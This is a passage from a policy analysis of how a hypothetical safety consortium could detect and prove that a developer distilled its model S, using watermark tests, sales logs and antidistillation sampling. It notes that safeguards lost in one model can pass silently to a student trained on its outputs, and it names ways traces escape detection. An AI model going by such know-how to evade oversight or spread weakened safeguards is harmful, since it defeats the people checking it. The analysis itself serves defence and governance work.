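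R is the main safety concern. Thousands of developers would have models with the same starting weights, and some would use one version to generate training data for another. If the first version had lost its safeguards, the second might lose some of its own, even if its developer checked every line of the data. The proposed licence for R exempts this kind of training from the billion-token limit, which makes the licence's safety tests for published versions more important.

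Subliminal learning is less useful for tracing. C's student and S probably have different base models, so C's student probably wouldn't pick up S's hidden traits this way, and their absence would not rule out distillation. If two versions of R share an odd habit, that could suggest that one taught the other. But tests on the weights would show only that both descend from R, so the inspector would need other evidence of which was the teacher.

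### Answers that teach less

The consortium could also try to make S's answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that favours tokens that are likely under the teacher's probabilities and also tend to make a student trained on them worse. The method uses a stand-in student to estimate this harm, and a single setting controls how much weight the harm gets in the choice of tokens.

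*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that defences that lower the student's accuracy on school maths by about 40 per cent also lower the teacher's by 20 per cent. A hospital paying to use the teacher would not accept that loss. The protection may not last either, since *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail once the developer adds reinforcement learning.

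Giving deliberately worse answers seems a bad choice for a body whose purpose is safety. If the consortium suspects a customer, it can refuse the request or hide S's reasoning, and the customer will at least know that something is missing.

### What the consortium could prove about C

If S's answers carried a watermark and an inspector had the weights of C's student, the inspector could feed the student the answers S sold to the accounts the consortium suspects. C trained the student on 16 billion tokens from S, over 1,000 times as much marked text as in the 2024 experiment. The student is larger than the ones in these studies, and S's mark might be subtler than the one used in 2024, but the test would probably still give a p-value far below one in 100 million.

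C could reply that its model picked up the mark from S's answers on the web. The logs can help the inspector check this by showing which answers were sold only to the suspected accounts. The inspector would compare the student's predictions on those answers with its predictions on similar ones that S had just written and nobody had seen. If the student follows the mark much more closely in the sold answers, it almost certainly trained on them, and it probably didn't get them from the web unless someone had published them.

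This might work even if C bought the answers through intermediaries. In the 2024 study, when 5 per cent of the training data was watermarked, the test gave a p-value below 10^-5 even though only a thousandth of the text the inspector checked had been used in training. The consortium could therefore search through many answers sold to other customers for the ones C used. It would have to store those answers for years, including the hospital's letters, so member governments might prefer to keep only the logs of customers who buy in bulk.

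The tests wouldn't show how many tokens C used, which matters for the billion-token limit. The logs record how many the accounts received, but C could claim that it threw most of them away. Once a test shows that a developer used some of what it bought, the law could presume that it used all of it, unless its training records show otherwise.

A tribunal would also need to trust the test. The consortium could try thousands of keys and report the one that happened to fit, so it should deposit its key with the tribunal before it sells any answers. An independent expert could then run the test with that key and a large set of decoy keys. Publishing the key instead would help people remove or forge the mark. AI companies already keep their keys secret. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that in November most people still had no way to test a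 text for Claude's mark.

If the inspector can only query the student, the evidence is weaker, and further training by C could hide the trace altogether. D's model, trained on the answers of C's student, would probably carry too little of the mark for anyone to find. If C keeps its student on its own 16 chips and gives nobody else access, the consortium can't run any of these tests and would know only that some accounts had bought 16 billion tokens.
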